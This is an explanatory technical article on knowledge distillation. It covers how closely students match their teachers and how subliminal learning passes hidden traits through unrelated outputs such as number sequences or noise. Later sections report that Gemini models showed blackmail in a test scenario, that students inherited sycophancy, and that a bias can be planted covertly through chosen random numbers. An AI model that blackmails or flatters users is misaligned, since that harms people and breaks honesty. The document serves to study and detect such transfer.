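Top-1 agreement and KL measure different things. For the teacher label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the students (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) both match the teacher's top choice, with KLs of 0.027 and 0.201 nats. For the label (0.45, 0.40, 0.15), a student that outputs (0.42, 0.43, 0.15) has a KL of only 0.002 nats but picks a different class.

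Accuracy compares the student with the correct answers, not with the teacher. A student that is more accurate than its teacher has not copied it exactly, since a perfect copy would make the same mistakes. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how much the two models can differ. They trained students on the matching loss alone, with a teacher that was either one network of the student's architecture or an average of five. The table gives test results, with accuracy and agreement in percent. IMDB is a collection of film reviews to classify as positive or negative.

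| Data | Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Agreement | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | one network | 74.8 | 75.3 | 85.5 | 0.217 |
| ImageNet | five networks | 76.7 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 0.142 |
| IMDB | one network | 79.4 | 80.4 | 86.5 | 0.124 |
| IMDB | five networks | 82.2 | 81.2 | 90.8 | 0.052 |

On IMDB, a student distilled from a single network was one percentage point more accurate than its teacher but disagreed with it on 13.5% of the reviews. With only two classes, exactly one of the models is right whenever they disagree. The student must therefore have corrected the teacher's errors on about 7.3% of the reviews and made new errors on about 6.3%.

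Higher fidelity can lower the student's accuracy toward the teacher's when the two are the same size. When the teacher is better, such as an ensemble, the student usually gains from copying it more closely. In Stanton and colleagues' ensemble experiments, the student with the highest fidelity was not always the most accurate, but it was always the best calibrated.

### Agreement that does not come from copying

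Two accurate models often agree even if neither has learned from the other. Stanton and colleagues give the example of three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%, even though the middle model was not distilled from the strongest.

One control is to train a second teacher independently, in the same way as the first, and distill it into its own student with an identical procedure. If both students agree with the first teacher equally often, the first student's agreement comes from being a good classifier, not from copying that particular teacher.

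One experiment on CIFAR-100 trained students to copy a five-network ensemble, using several kinds of data augmentation. The best recipe, which blended pairs of images and used T = 4, reached 86% agreement with the ensemble on test images, compared with 84.5% for ordinary crops and flips at the same temperature. As a control, other students were trained to copy an independent teacher, and they often agreed with the ensemble nearly as well.

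Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, used a control that needs no second teacher. They trained a network on hard labels, starting from the teacher's initial weights but with the training data in a different order. For a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet, this control disagreed with the teacher on 15.3% of test images, and the distilled student disagreed on 15.1%. When they trained the teacher with heavy augmentation, the control disagreed on 19.6% and the student on 13.6%, so this student had clearly learned something specific to its teacher.

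The first teacher's soft labels probably contained little information beyond the correct class. Its training loss of 0.0014 means it gave the correct class a probability of about 99.9% on a typical training image, and distillation ran at T = 1, so the soft labels were nearly hard. The augmented teacher's loss of 0.67 corresponds to a probability of about 51%.

Distillation raised students' agreement with the teacher more where the teacher was wrong than where it was right. With the augmented teacher, agreement rose by about 12 points on images the teacher misclassified, far more than on those it classified correctly. For a small language model trained on Shakespeare, agreement rose by about 10 points on the teacher's wrong predictions and just over 2 on its correct ones. Mason-Williams and colleagues regard this as a safety concern because distillation may amplify errors.

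Part of the asymmetry is expected, however. Any accurate model already agrees with the teacher on most inputs that the teacher gets right, so agreement there has little room to rise. On inputs the teacher gets wrong, many wrong answers are possible, and an independent model will often give a different one. Agreement on the teacher's mistakes is therefore a sensitive sign of copying, because a student's own accuracy cannot produce it.

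### Too little data, or an optimiser that stops short

Stanton and colleagues distinguish two causes of low fidelity. The first, which they call a problem of identifiability, is that the training inputs may not determine the teacher's function, so a student can match every label it sees and still differ from the teacher on other inputs. The second is that the optimiser may fail to match the student to the teacher even on the training inputs.

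In an easy case, more data was enough for the student to match its teacher closely. The teacher was a small network trained on 200 handwritten digits, with an accuracy of about 85%. Its student had the same architecture and was trained to match it on the full MNIST training set plus up to about 700,000 further images of handwritten characters. The student's agreement with the teacher on test images rose above 99%.

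The same approach did not work for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. Adding 50,000 images from a generative model raised student-teacher agreement on test images, but it stayed below 80%. Students distilled on the half of CIFAR-100 that the teachers had not trained on agreed with them more often than students distilled on the teachers' own half, but even the best of these setups reached only about 85% agreement.

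The student needs many different inputs to learn the teacher's function, but each addition makes the optimisation harder, so the student matches the teacher less closely during training. With crops and flips, the ResNet-56 students matched the teacher almost perfectly on the training images. With the 50,000 generated images added, training agreement fell to 95%, and with a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes it fell to 60%. That combination still gave better test agreement than some recipes with much higher training agreement.

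One experiment isolated the effect of the optimiser by distilling a ResNet-20 into an identical network. Both networks had their batch normalisation layers replaced, because the statistics those layers store can make two networks with the same weights give different predictions. The teacher's own weights were therefore a perfect solution for the student. After 300 epochs the student agreed with the teacher on 78.95% of the training images, and after 5,000 epochs on 83.3%. The longer run also dropped weight decay, so the extra epochs may not explain the whole gain. Using Adam instead of SGD lowered agreement.

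They then started the student part of the way from random weights $\theta_r$ to the trained teacher's weights $\theta_t$:

$$\theta_{start} = \lambda\,\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_r$$

With λ = 0.25 or less, training ended at a poor solution that disagreed substantially with the teacher. With λ = 0.375, the loss fell to its optimal value and agreement was nearly 100%. The loss surface seems to have separate valleys, and gradient descent stays in the one where it starts.

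Starting students from the teacher's initial, untrained weights did not help them match the teacher. These students agreed with the teacher on 77.1% of test images, compared with 77.2% for students that started from unrelated random weights, and the two groups' KL differed by no more than 0.002 nats. A shared starting point can still matter for hidden traits, which the next section covers.

These experiments suggest a way to diagnose why a student doesn't match its teacher. If agreement is high on the training inputs but low on held-out ones, the student probably needs more or different data. If agreement is already low on the training inputs, more data will not fix it, and the more likely cause is the optimiser or the student's size. This test requires measuring training agreement on the augmented inputs that the student saw.

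### When fidelity and accuracy rise together

Stanton and colleagues found that higher fidelity to the teacher often did not mean higher accuracy. In October 2025, Lanzillotta and colleagues reported a strong correlation between gains in agreement with the teacher and gains in accuracy when students were trained on a fraction of the teacher's data. They measured both gains against an identical network trained on hard labels. Agreement never reached 100%.

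The two results are compatible. A student with the same architecture and data as the teacher would become about as good as the teacher from hard labels alone, so copying the teacher adds little. When the student has a tenth of the data, the teacher has learned far more than the student could learn from the labels, so copying the teacher helps.

The correlation does not prove that copying caused the gain, because higher accuracy itself makes agreement more likely. In the CIFAR-100 experiment described earlier, the hard-label student trained on a tenth of the data was 35.4% accurate. Even if it repeated all the teacher's mistakes, it could agree with the 74.4%-accurate teacher on at most 61% of the images. The distilled student was 60.8% accurate, so it could agree on up to 86%. An independent-teacher control would help to separate the effect of copying from the effect of accuracy.

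Lanzillotta and colleagues also trained students on up to 20 times as much data as the teacher, using a synthetic version of CIFAR-10. The gap between training and test agreement shrank roughly with the square root of the amount of data, but both kinds of agreement levelled off below 100%, even when the teacher was smaller than the student. This is consistent with the optimiser stopping before the student fully matches the teacher, although they warn that they had not tuned the training settings. Higher temperatures raised test accuracy but lowered training agreement, so the temperature that produces the most accurate student may not produce the closest match to the teacher.

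### Fidelity of a language model

Fang and colleagues point out that a student language model that closely matches its teacher on a reference text may not match it on text the student generates. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) therefore measures fidelity on complete responses.

*ResOPD* (2026) uses a different measure, the teacher's average negative log-probability for the text that the student writes. In a run on mathematics, it fell from about 0.46 to 0.36 nats per token, while a competing method levelled off at about 0.385. Lower values mean that the teacher finds the student's text more likely. At a single position, the expected value is

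$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = H(q) + D_{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

A student can therefore lower this number by matching the teacher better or by producing less varied text. For the teacher label (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), a perfect copy scores 0.802 nats, but a student that always answers "cat" scores 0.357. A student stuck in one of the loops described earlier would also get a very low score. The score is easier to interpret beside the teacher's score on its own text, which a perfect copy would match.

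### A collapsed student with the same agreement

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) reported in *LastOPD* a case in which agreement did not reveal a nearly complete failure. They distilled Qwen3-4B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics problems, using text the student had written. Some students learned to match the teacher's hidden states (the vectors passed from one layer to the next), either instead of or in addition to its next-token probabilities.

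One student trained to match the teacher's hidden states at every layer, with no loss term on its next-token predictions. Its score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 25 to 46 in ten training steps and then fell to about 11 by step 62. Over the same period, the similarity that the loss rewarded rose from 0.97 to 0.98. Another student trained to match only the last layer's states, and over the first ten steps its training shifted from this loss to the usual token loss.

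| Student | Last-layer agreement with the teacher | MATH-500 test score |
|---|---|---|
| hidden states at every layer, throughout | 0.62 | 12.12 |
| last layer only, for ten steps, then token loss | 0.63 | 58.95 |

Agreement here means that the two models' last layers predict the same next token. Each score comes from a single run, but a gap of 47 points is too large to attribute to chance, and the gap was similar with a larger teacher.

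The collapsed student kept the teacher's style but could no longer chain steps together. Asked for the greatest common divisor of 128 and 144, it laid out the Euclidean algorithm with headings and a boxed answer, but divided 128 by 16 and got 1. About two-thirds of its responses were short and ended in a wrong boxed answer, and fewer than one in ten were loops. Logging response length and repetition, which exposed the collapses described earlier, would have given little warning of this one.

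Agreement with the teacher can stay almost the same while accuracy drops sharply, because agreement counts every token equally. Both students differed from the teacher on more than a third of the tokens. Many of these differences are harmless, like writing "so" instead of "thus", but a wrong digit counts just as much. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, of which 20 determine the result. A student that gets each of the 20 right 97% of the time solves 54% of the problems, if its errors are independent and it never recovers from one. At 90% it solves 12%, though its overall agreement would be only 0.3 percentage points lower.

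Hidden-state similarity was an even weaker guide. Before training, a standard measure already put it at 0.99 for the middle layers of the two models, although the student scored 24.5 on MATH-500 and the teacher 82.9. Most of this similarity came from a few dimensions with very large values. Removing those dimensions from the loss lowered the collapsed student's validation score further, from 11.33 to 5.60, so they did not cause the collapse.

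Yang and colleagues think the every-layer loss forced layers that do different work to match. The teacher's answer becomes readable only in its last two layers, while the student's emerges gradually. A pair of models with the same architecture and lineage did not collapse. Adding the usual token loss to the every-layer method restored the score to 53.70, about the same as the token loss alone (53.40).

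### An order for the tests

No single measure detects all of these failures. The tests below are ordered from least to most work to run, and each can detect failures that the earlier ones miss.

1. Compare the student's loss with the constant-student threshold, computed on the same held-out inputs, at the same temperature and with the same direction of KL. This detects a student that ignores its input. If the loss is above the threshold, the student information shows whether the outputs are almost constant or vary but match the teacher badly.

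2. Compare top-choice agreement with the share of inputs on which the teacher picks its commonest class. This detects a student that agrees mainly by always guessing that class. If the teacher picks one class 99% of the time, a student with 99.2% agreement has closed only a fifth of the gap between guessing and perfect agreement. For a language model, the untrained student's agreement is a stricter baseline than the commonest token.

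3. Run the independent-teacher control. This detects a student that agrees with the teacher only because both are accurate. Suppose the student agrees with its own teacher on 84.5% of inputs and the control student agrees with that same teacher on 83%. Only the difference of 1.5 points is evidence of copying, and it should hold up over several random seeds. When a second teacher is too expensive, a student trained on hard labels can serve as a weaker control, which leaves out any general benefit of soft labels.

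4. Break down agreement and KL by class. This detects a student that copies the teacher on common inputs and fails on rare ones. Some classes may need extra test data, since with 100 inputs an agreement of 50% has a standard error of 5 points. It also helps to separate the inputs that the teacher gets right from those it gets wrong. High agreement on the wrong ones shows that the student has copied the teacher's errors, which may be a reason to correct the teacher or add hard labels.

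5. Test the student on the task it will do, on whole answers that it writes itself. This detects small errors that add up, such as those of the collapsed mathematics student. The test should cover whatever the users depend on. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, cites a test of distilled code models that changes programs without changing what they do and then compares the student's behaviour with the teacher's. It found discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy had missed. The test should also use the final checkpoint, or whichever one people will run, because a good score at step 10 says little about step 62.

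## Checking for traits the student was not meant to learn

The tests in the previous section cover only behaviour that someone chose to measure, but a student can also come to resemble its teacher in ways nobody thought to test. In subliminal learning, a student acquires a trait of its teacher from outputs that have no visible connection with that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their study in 2026. In their best-known experiments, a teacher with a favourite animal wrote number sequences, and a student trained on them came to share the preference. According to Nature Asia, such a student named the teacher's favourite 60% of the time, compared with 12% without such a teacher.

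### Digits learned from noise

The simplest version of the effect needs only a small network and the MNIST digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment by Cloud and colleagues 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network has 13 outputs, one for each digit and three that stand for nothing.

1. Create a network with random weights and make two copies, the teacher and the student.
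2. Train the teacher on 50,000 images of digits, with a loss that covers only the ten digit outputs. The spare outputs change too, because the network computes them from the same hidden layers.
3. Train the student on 60,000 images of random noise, with a KL loss that covers only the three spare outputs.
4. Test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

The student was trained without any digit images, digit labels or digit outputs. It classified 55.3% of the test digits correctly on average, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing gives about 10%.

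The teacher information of these labels is at most log 3, or 1.10 nats, but it does not predict what the student can learn. A loss below this threshold shows only that the student's spare outputs respond to the noise. The student's ability to read digits comes from changes in its hidden layers, which the threshold does not limit.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, ran the controls on a network with one hidden layer:

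| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| different initial weights | 9.52% |
| same initial weights, no distillation | 8.37% |
| same initial weights, only the spare outputs' own weights trained | 8.37% |
| same initial weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |

Each soft label is in effect a measurement of the teacher's weights, as in the earlier experiments with memorised labels. But the student with different initial weights also received such measurements and learned nothing about digits, so starting from the same weights as the teacher is essential here.

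### The first-order theorem

A network with a single weight w shared by two outputs shows how a student can learn digits by matching its teacher on noise, and why this depends on the two models starting out alike. For an input x, let the digit output be 3wx and the spare output 0.5wx, and let both models start at w = 1. Training on digits raises the teacher's w to 1.1. For a noise input of x = 2, the teacher's spare output is now 1.1 and the student's is 1.0. To match it, the student must raise w to 1.1, which also gives it the teacher's digit output for every x. If the student's spare output were instead −0.5wx, it would have to move w to −1.1 to match the teacher's 1.1, which would reverse its digit output.

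Cloud and colleagues proved a general version for one small training step. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared initial weights and $L_T$ the loss that the teacher trains on. The teacher takes one step, $\Delta_T = -\varepsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$. Write J for the matrix of derivatives of the distilled outputs with respect to the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student trains on half the squared difference, its first step is

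$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T$$

where η is the learning rate. The two steps can never point in opposing directions:

$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \eta\, \|J \Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

Because $\Delta_T$ points down the gradient of $L_T$, the student's step also lowers the teacher's loss, or leaves it unchanged:

$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \|J \Delta_T\|^2 \le 0$$

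This holds for any training inputs, including noise. The student gains nothing only if the teacher's change does not affect the distilled outputs on those inputs. A KL loss puts another matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the signs stay the same.

The result requires identical initial weights and changes small enough for the linear approximation. With different initial weights, the gap between the models is mostly the random difference between their starting points, so closing it does not move the student in the direction the teacher learned. If the teacher takes many steps, its total displacement is no longer parallel to the gradient of $L_T$. The student's first step still points toward the teacher, but it may not improve performance on the teacher's task.

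### What happens over many steps

The theorem covers only the first step of distillation, which in practice takes thousands. Li and colleagues extended the calculation by splitting each later update into three parts. One part always pushes the student toward the teacher's task. The other two come from the drift of the weights and from the teacher's other training examples. Li and colleagues treat these two, without proof, as noise that averages out.

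At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient of the distillation loss with the gradient that would improve digit classification. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of the steps, but it averaged only 0.0075. Two random directions in the space of the network's 270,000 weights would typically have a cosine of about 0.002 in magnitude.

Removing the small shared component from every update cut accuracy on digits from 55.3% to 10.1%, so this component caused the learning. The distillation loss curves with and without it looked the same, so the training log would not have shown which student had learned to read digits.

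Liminal training, a milder remedy, adds a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to the initial model's early in training and then fades. It slowed the learning but did not prevent it, and the student still reached 49.0%. A developer looking for unknown traits cannot remove the shared component completely, because that requires knowing the trait and having data for it.

The theorem suggests a way to predict transfer before training. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, computed the cosine between the student's first update and the teacher's total displacement from the shared initial weights. Across 54 kinds of noise image, this score had a rank correlation of about 0.95 with the student's final accuracy on digits. The fall in the distillation loss had a correlation of −0.13 with that accuracy. Madl also used the score to predict accuracy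 for five new kinds of noise before training any student on them, with an average error of 0.059. He had expected high-frequency noise to transfer little, but the predicted accuracy was 0.815 and the student reached 0.825.

### Why shared weights did not raise fidelity

Stanton and colleagues found that starting a student from the teacher's initial weights did not improve its agreement with the teacher on test images. Both results can hold because the theorem gives the direction of a step, not how close the student gets to the teacher. Even a small move toward the teacher satisfies the theorem, and the digit students remained far from perfect.

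The comparisons also had different baselines. Stanton's students all learned from the teacher's class probabilities for real photographs, whatever their starting weights, so any extra effect of the shared weights would have been small by comparison. The digit student had no other source of information about digits, so even a weak effect was visible.

The push may also weaken when the teacher moves far from its starting point. In Madl's small network, the cosine between the student's actual first update and the update predicted by the linear approximation fell from 0.98 to 0.87 as the teacher moved further. Stanton's larger network, trained to classify 100 kinds of photograph, had probably moved much further. A high or low fidelity score on the intended task is therefore poor evidence of whether the student picked up hidden traits.

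### Language models trained on sampled text

Most experiments on language models use sampled text rather than soft labels, so the student sees only the tokens that the teacher chose. In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, a hidden instruction saying that it loves cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything else, then trained a copy of the same model, without the instruction, on the remaining replies. The original model named the cat as its favourite animal in 3.1% of answers, a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction did so in 2.9%, and the student of the cat-loving teacher did so in 91.1%. When the cat-loving teacher answered medical questions instead of continuing numbers, its student's rate was 34.3%.

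Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, attribute this to a single direction in the model's hidden states. A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the hidden states while the model runs, to push its behaviour toward some trait. They computed a teacher vector by averaging the difference between the teacher's hidden states under the cat instruction and under a neutral one, and a student vector by averaging the change that training made to the student's hidden states. The two vectors became closely aligned during training, while the vector of a student trained on neutral numbers had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the teacher's.

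Experiments that removed or added these vectors tested whether they cause the transfer. When the teacher kept its instruction but had its vector removed while it wrote its numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the vector to a teacher without the instruction was enough to pass the preference on. Resetting the student's hidden states to their original values along the student vector removed more than half of the effect, so the vector is the main cause but not the only one.

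The account also predicts which traits transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher vector to the original model never made it name the animal, and students did not pick up the preference. Across all 16, the vector's effect correlated with the student's final preference at 0.75. Students learned even random steering vectors, but these had no meaning that could show up in behaviour.

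Blank and colleagues give a similar reason why the effect is weak between model families. A vector for "cat" changes a model's statements about cats and also affects unrelated outputs, such as numbers. The filter removes the statements about cats but leaves the side effects, which depend on how that particular model represents things. In their test, a model's own vector helped it predict its own biased numbers, but OLMo's vectors worsened its predictions of Qwen's numbers.

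Whether the student acquired the trait also depended on the optimiser. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. With plain SGD, a few of the added parameters had very large gradients that drowned out the weak signal along the teacher vector. Adam prevented this by rescaling the steps. The SGD runs reached a similarly low loss without acquiring the trait, so again we can't tell from a low loss whether the trait was passed on.

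### How firm the conditions are

Later results show that these conditions are not reliable safeguards. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used 160-million-parameter Pythia models, which come in versions that differ only in their initial weights or in the order of their training data. They trained thousands of students on number sequences and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

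| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| different model family (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

All of these counts are far above what chance would produce. Transfer is much stronger when the teacher and student share a model. It can also occur when they don't, but most students whose model differed from the teacher's showed no effect that stood out from the controls.

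Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with plain SGD, using a much higher learning rate, and without LoRA. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect vanished in Qwen2.5-7B when they trained all the weights. With LoRA, it was strongest at an intermediate size of the added matrices, and the best size differed between animals. Pythia-160M is more than 40 times smaller than that Qwen model, so both findings may be right for their own models. A developer cannot infer from either that a given choice of optimiser prevents transfer.

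Part of the signal in the numbers is how often the teacher used each one. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that kept only these frequencies. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models.

A model may pick up a trait from random numbers without a teacher. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on uniformly random numbers. They used the model itself to estimate which numbers pushed it away from naming the elephant as its favourite animal, and left those numbers, 27% of the total, out of the loss. The model then named the elephant 80% of the time, up from 17%. Leaving out the same share at random had almost no effect. The most effective choice of numbers varied between models, and even between versions of one model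 trained with different seeds. Reading the data therefore cannot reveal such a bias, because the link between a number and an animal is specific to each model.

### Traits that pass through ordinary answers

Sampled text can also carry skills. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a teacher fine-tuned to count letters in words passed some of that skill to a student through the teacher's answers to unrelated instructions.

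Developers usually train on such ordinary answers rather than on numbers, and the inherited traits may then be easier to explain. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines three unwanted traits of the company's Gemini models: disbelief that the year is 2026, expressions of distress when a user keeps rejecting the model's answers, and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, here on answers written by another model.

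The team trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to the same 10,000 prompts, varying only which model wrote the answers. Blackmail and disbelief about the date appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both largely disappeared when the answers came from the models behind the Olmo training data, or from Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1. The student's distress hardly depended on the choice of teacher.

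Filtering out the prompts linked to a trait did not work well. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, at least one of the two competing answers mentioned a date. Replacing the answers to only these prompts with another model's removed the disbelief, but deleting the prompts had almost no effect. Likewise, replacing the answers to the 540 prompts that led to role-play removed the blackmail, but deleting those prompts did little. Google DeepMind suggests that when the data no longer cover a behaviour, the student learns it from related behaviour in the remaining answers.

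Google DeepMind counts the results as evidence against subliminal learning because the teacher and student had different initial weights. Tang's cross-model results weaken that argument, but other evidence still favours an ordinary explanation. A small group of prompts plainly related to the trait was enough to cause it, whereas the number experiments have no such group.

### What soft labels add

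Tang and colleagues also tested soft labels, using on-policy distillation over the full vocabulary. They used ordinary passages as prompts and removed any that mentioned the target animal. The preference transferred more consistently and with less training than through numbers, and a few hundred different passages produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000.

Here the trait is not visible in the text, but it is visible in the teacher's token probabilities. The teacher placed words related to its favourite animal among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. When Tang and colleagues kept ten tokens per position and left 43 animal names out of the loss, transfer fell sharply, but it stayed above the control level when student and teacher were the same model.

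Madl made the same point with single words. He fine-tuned a teacher to favour one token, such as "seven", and trained a copy of the original model on the teacher's soft labels with that token left out of the loss. In a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the student's probability for "seven" on ordinary prompts rose from 0.00007 to about 0.5. When the omitted token was a brand name, its probability rose to an average of 0.40 across ten brands, ranging from 0.09 to 0.75.

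This happens because the output layer has one row of weights per token, and related tokens have similar rows. A teacher that favours "seven" also gives more probability to "eight" and "nine". The student changes its hidden states to match those probabilities, which also raises its probability of "seven". Leaving out the 100 closest tokens as well cut the transfer from 0.49 to 0.03, while leaving out 100 random tokens of similar frequency had no effect.

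Separately trained models develop much the same similarities between tokens. Students built from a different pretrained model, RedPajama-3B, acquired the masked trait as strongly as students that shared the teacher's starting weights (0.58 versus 0.53). This result could not be predicted from the digit experiments, where a student with different initial weights learned nothing.

### What a developer can check

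A useful control is a second student trained the same way on the outputs of a teacher without the suspected trait. Comparing the two students shows whether the trait was inherited from the teacher or came from fine-tuning itself.

The test should cover both the system prompt used in training and the one the student will run with in use. Nief and colleagues trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher under a system prompt that called the model ChatGPT. The student named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt, but in 13.0% with an empty prompt and 0.9% with the model's default prompt. Testing with only the empty or default prompt would have missed this strong preference.

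Questions should also cover neighbouring traits, because a test that asks only about the teacher's trait can easily miss a change in the student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how much students gained on each of 30 related answers when the teacher favoured one of them. In 75.3% of cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald made its student favour green. The teacher's own trait still transferred preferentially, since with 29 competitors, chance alone would put another answer first about 97% of the time.

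The student may even reverse the teacher's attitude. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers that loved cats and from teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers named a cat in 42% of answers and students of the cat-hating teachers in 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. But students of a teacher that hated the colour crimson rarely named it as their favourite. Testing for any change in how often a subject comes up is therefore safer than testing for a particular opinion about it.

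In one check that does not require a guess about the trait, Madl compared a finished student's next-token probabilities with those of control students and looked for the token whose probability had risen most abnormally. This separated students with a masked word preference from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999 for Pythia and 0.996 for Qwen. AUROC is the chance that the test ranks a random affected student above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. In the main test, the favoured word was among the top five tokens for all 32 students in each family. Removing the overlap between that word's output row and its neighbours' rows then eliminated the preference without damaging the model's other predictions.

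Amjith and colleagues instead used a "weight lens", which translates the difference between the student's weights and the original model's into the words that this difference favours. It identified the trait of nearly every student without access to the teacher or the training data. It also worked for traits such as colours, which did not appear in the images when an image generator used the student to process its prompts. The traits were all simple subjects, such as an animal, a pattern or an art style.

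Madl's score from the first training step is not a reliable substitute in pretrained models. It ranked traits well in Pythia-1B, with an AUROC of 0.94, but was no better than guessing in Qwen, with an AUROC of 0.49. Even in Pythia, the correlation was not causal. When the student was built from a separately trained version of the model, the score fell to a quarter of its value although transfer was slightly stronger, so a low score would have wrongly suggested that the student was safe.

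If a test finds an inherited trait in a student trained on sampled answers, Google DeepMind's results suggest that replacing the relevant answers with another model's is better than deleting them. A student trained on the new answers needs the same tests, because the other model has traits of its own.

### Behaviour without a telltale word

Sycophancy, agreeing with users whether or not they are right, is harder to detect. Madl trained a teacher to agree with claims and distilled it into a student on soft labels, leaving words of agreement and correction out of the loss. He measured the increase in the student's agreement with false claims minus the increase for true claims, so that a general habit of answering "yes" would not count. On Gemma-3-1B, the student acquired 0.63 of the teacher's effect, averaged over three seeds. Leaving out related words as well lowered this only to 0.59, so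 the behaviour does not pass through the output rows as the word preferences do. The training prompts contained factual claims, so this is a weaker kind of hidden transfer than learning from numbers or noise.

The scan for abnormal tokens flagged these students as unusual, but no single token represented the sycophancy, and editing the rows of the flagged tokens left it unchanged. The first-step score was slightly positive but varied too little to predict anything. Storing the student's weights in bfloat16 during training barely affected the sycophancy, although it cut the transfer of a masked word in Pythia from 0.51 to 0.04.

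A direct test does find the trait, since that is how Madl measured it. He also had a separate model judge the students' free-form replies, and the result for sycophancy was the same. Direct tests miss behaviours that nobody has thought to test for and that depend on the situation instead of raising the probability of a word. No published check reliably finds these in a finished student. Madl concludes that control has to come earlier, from knowing the teacher and how the distillation data was produced.
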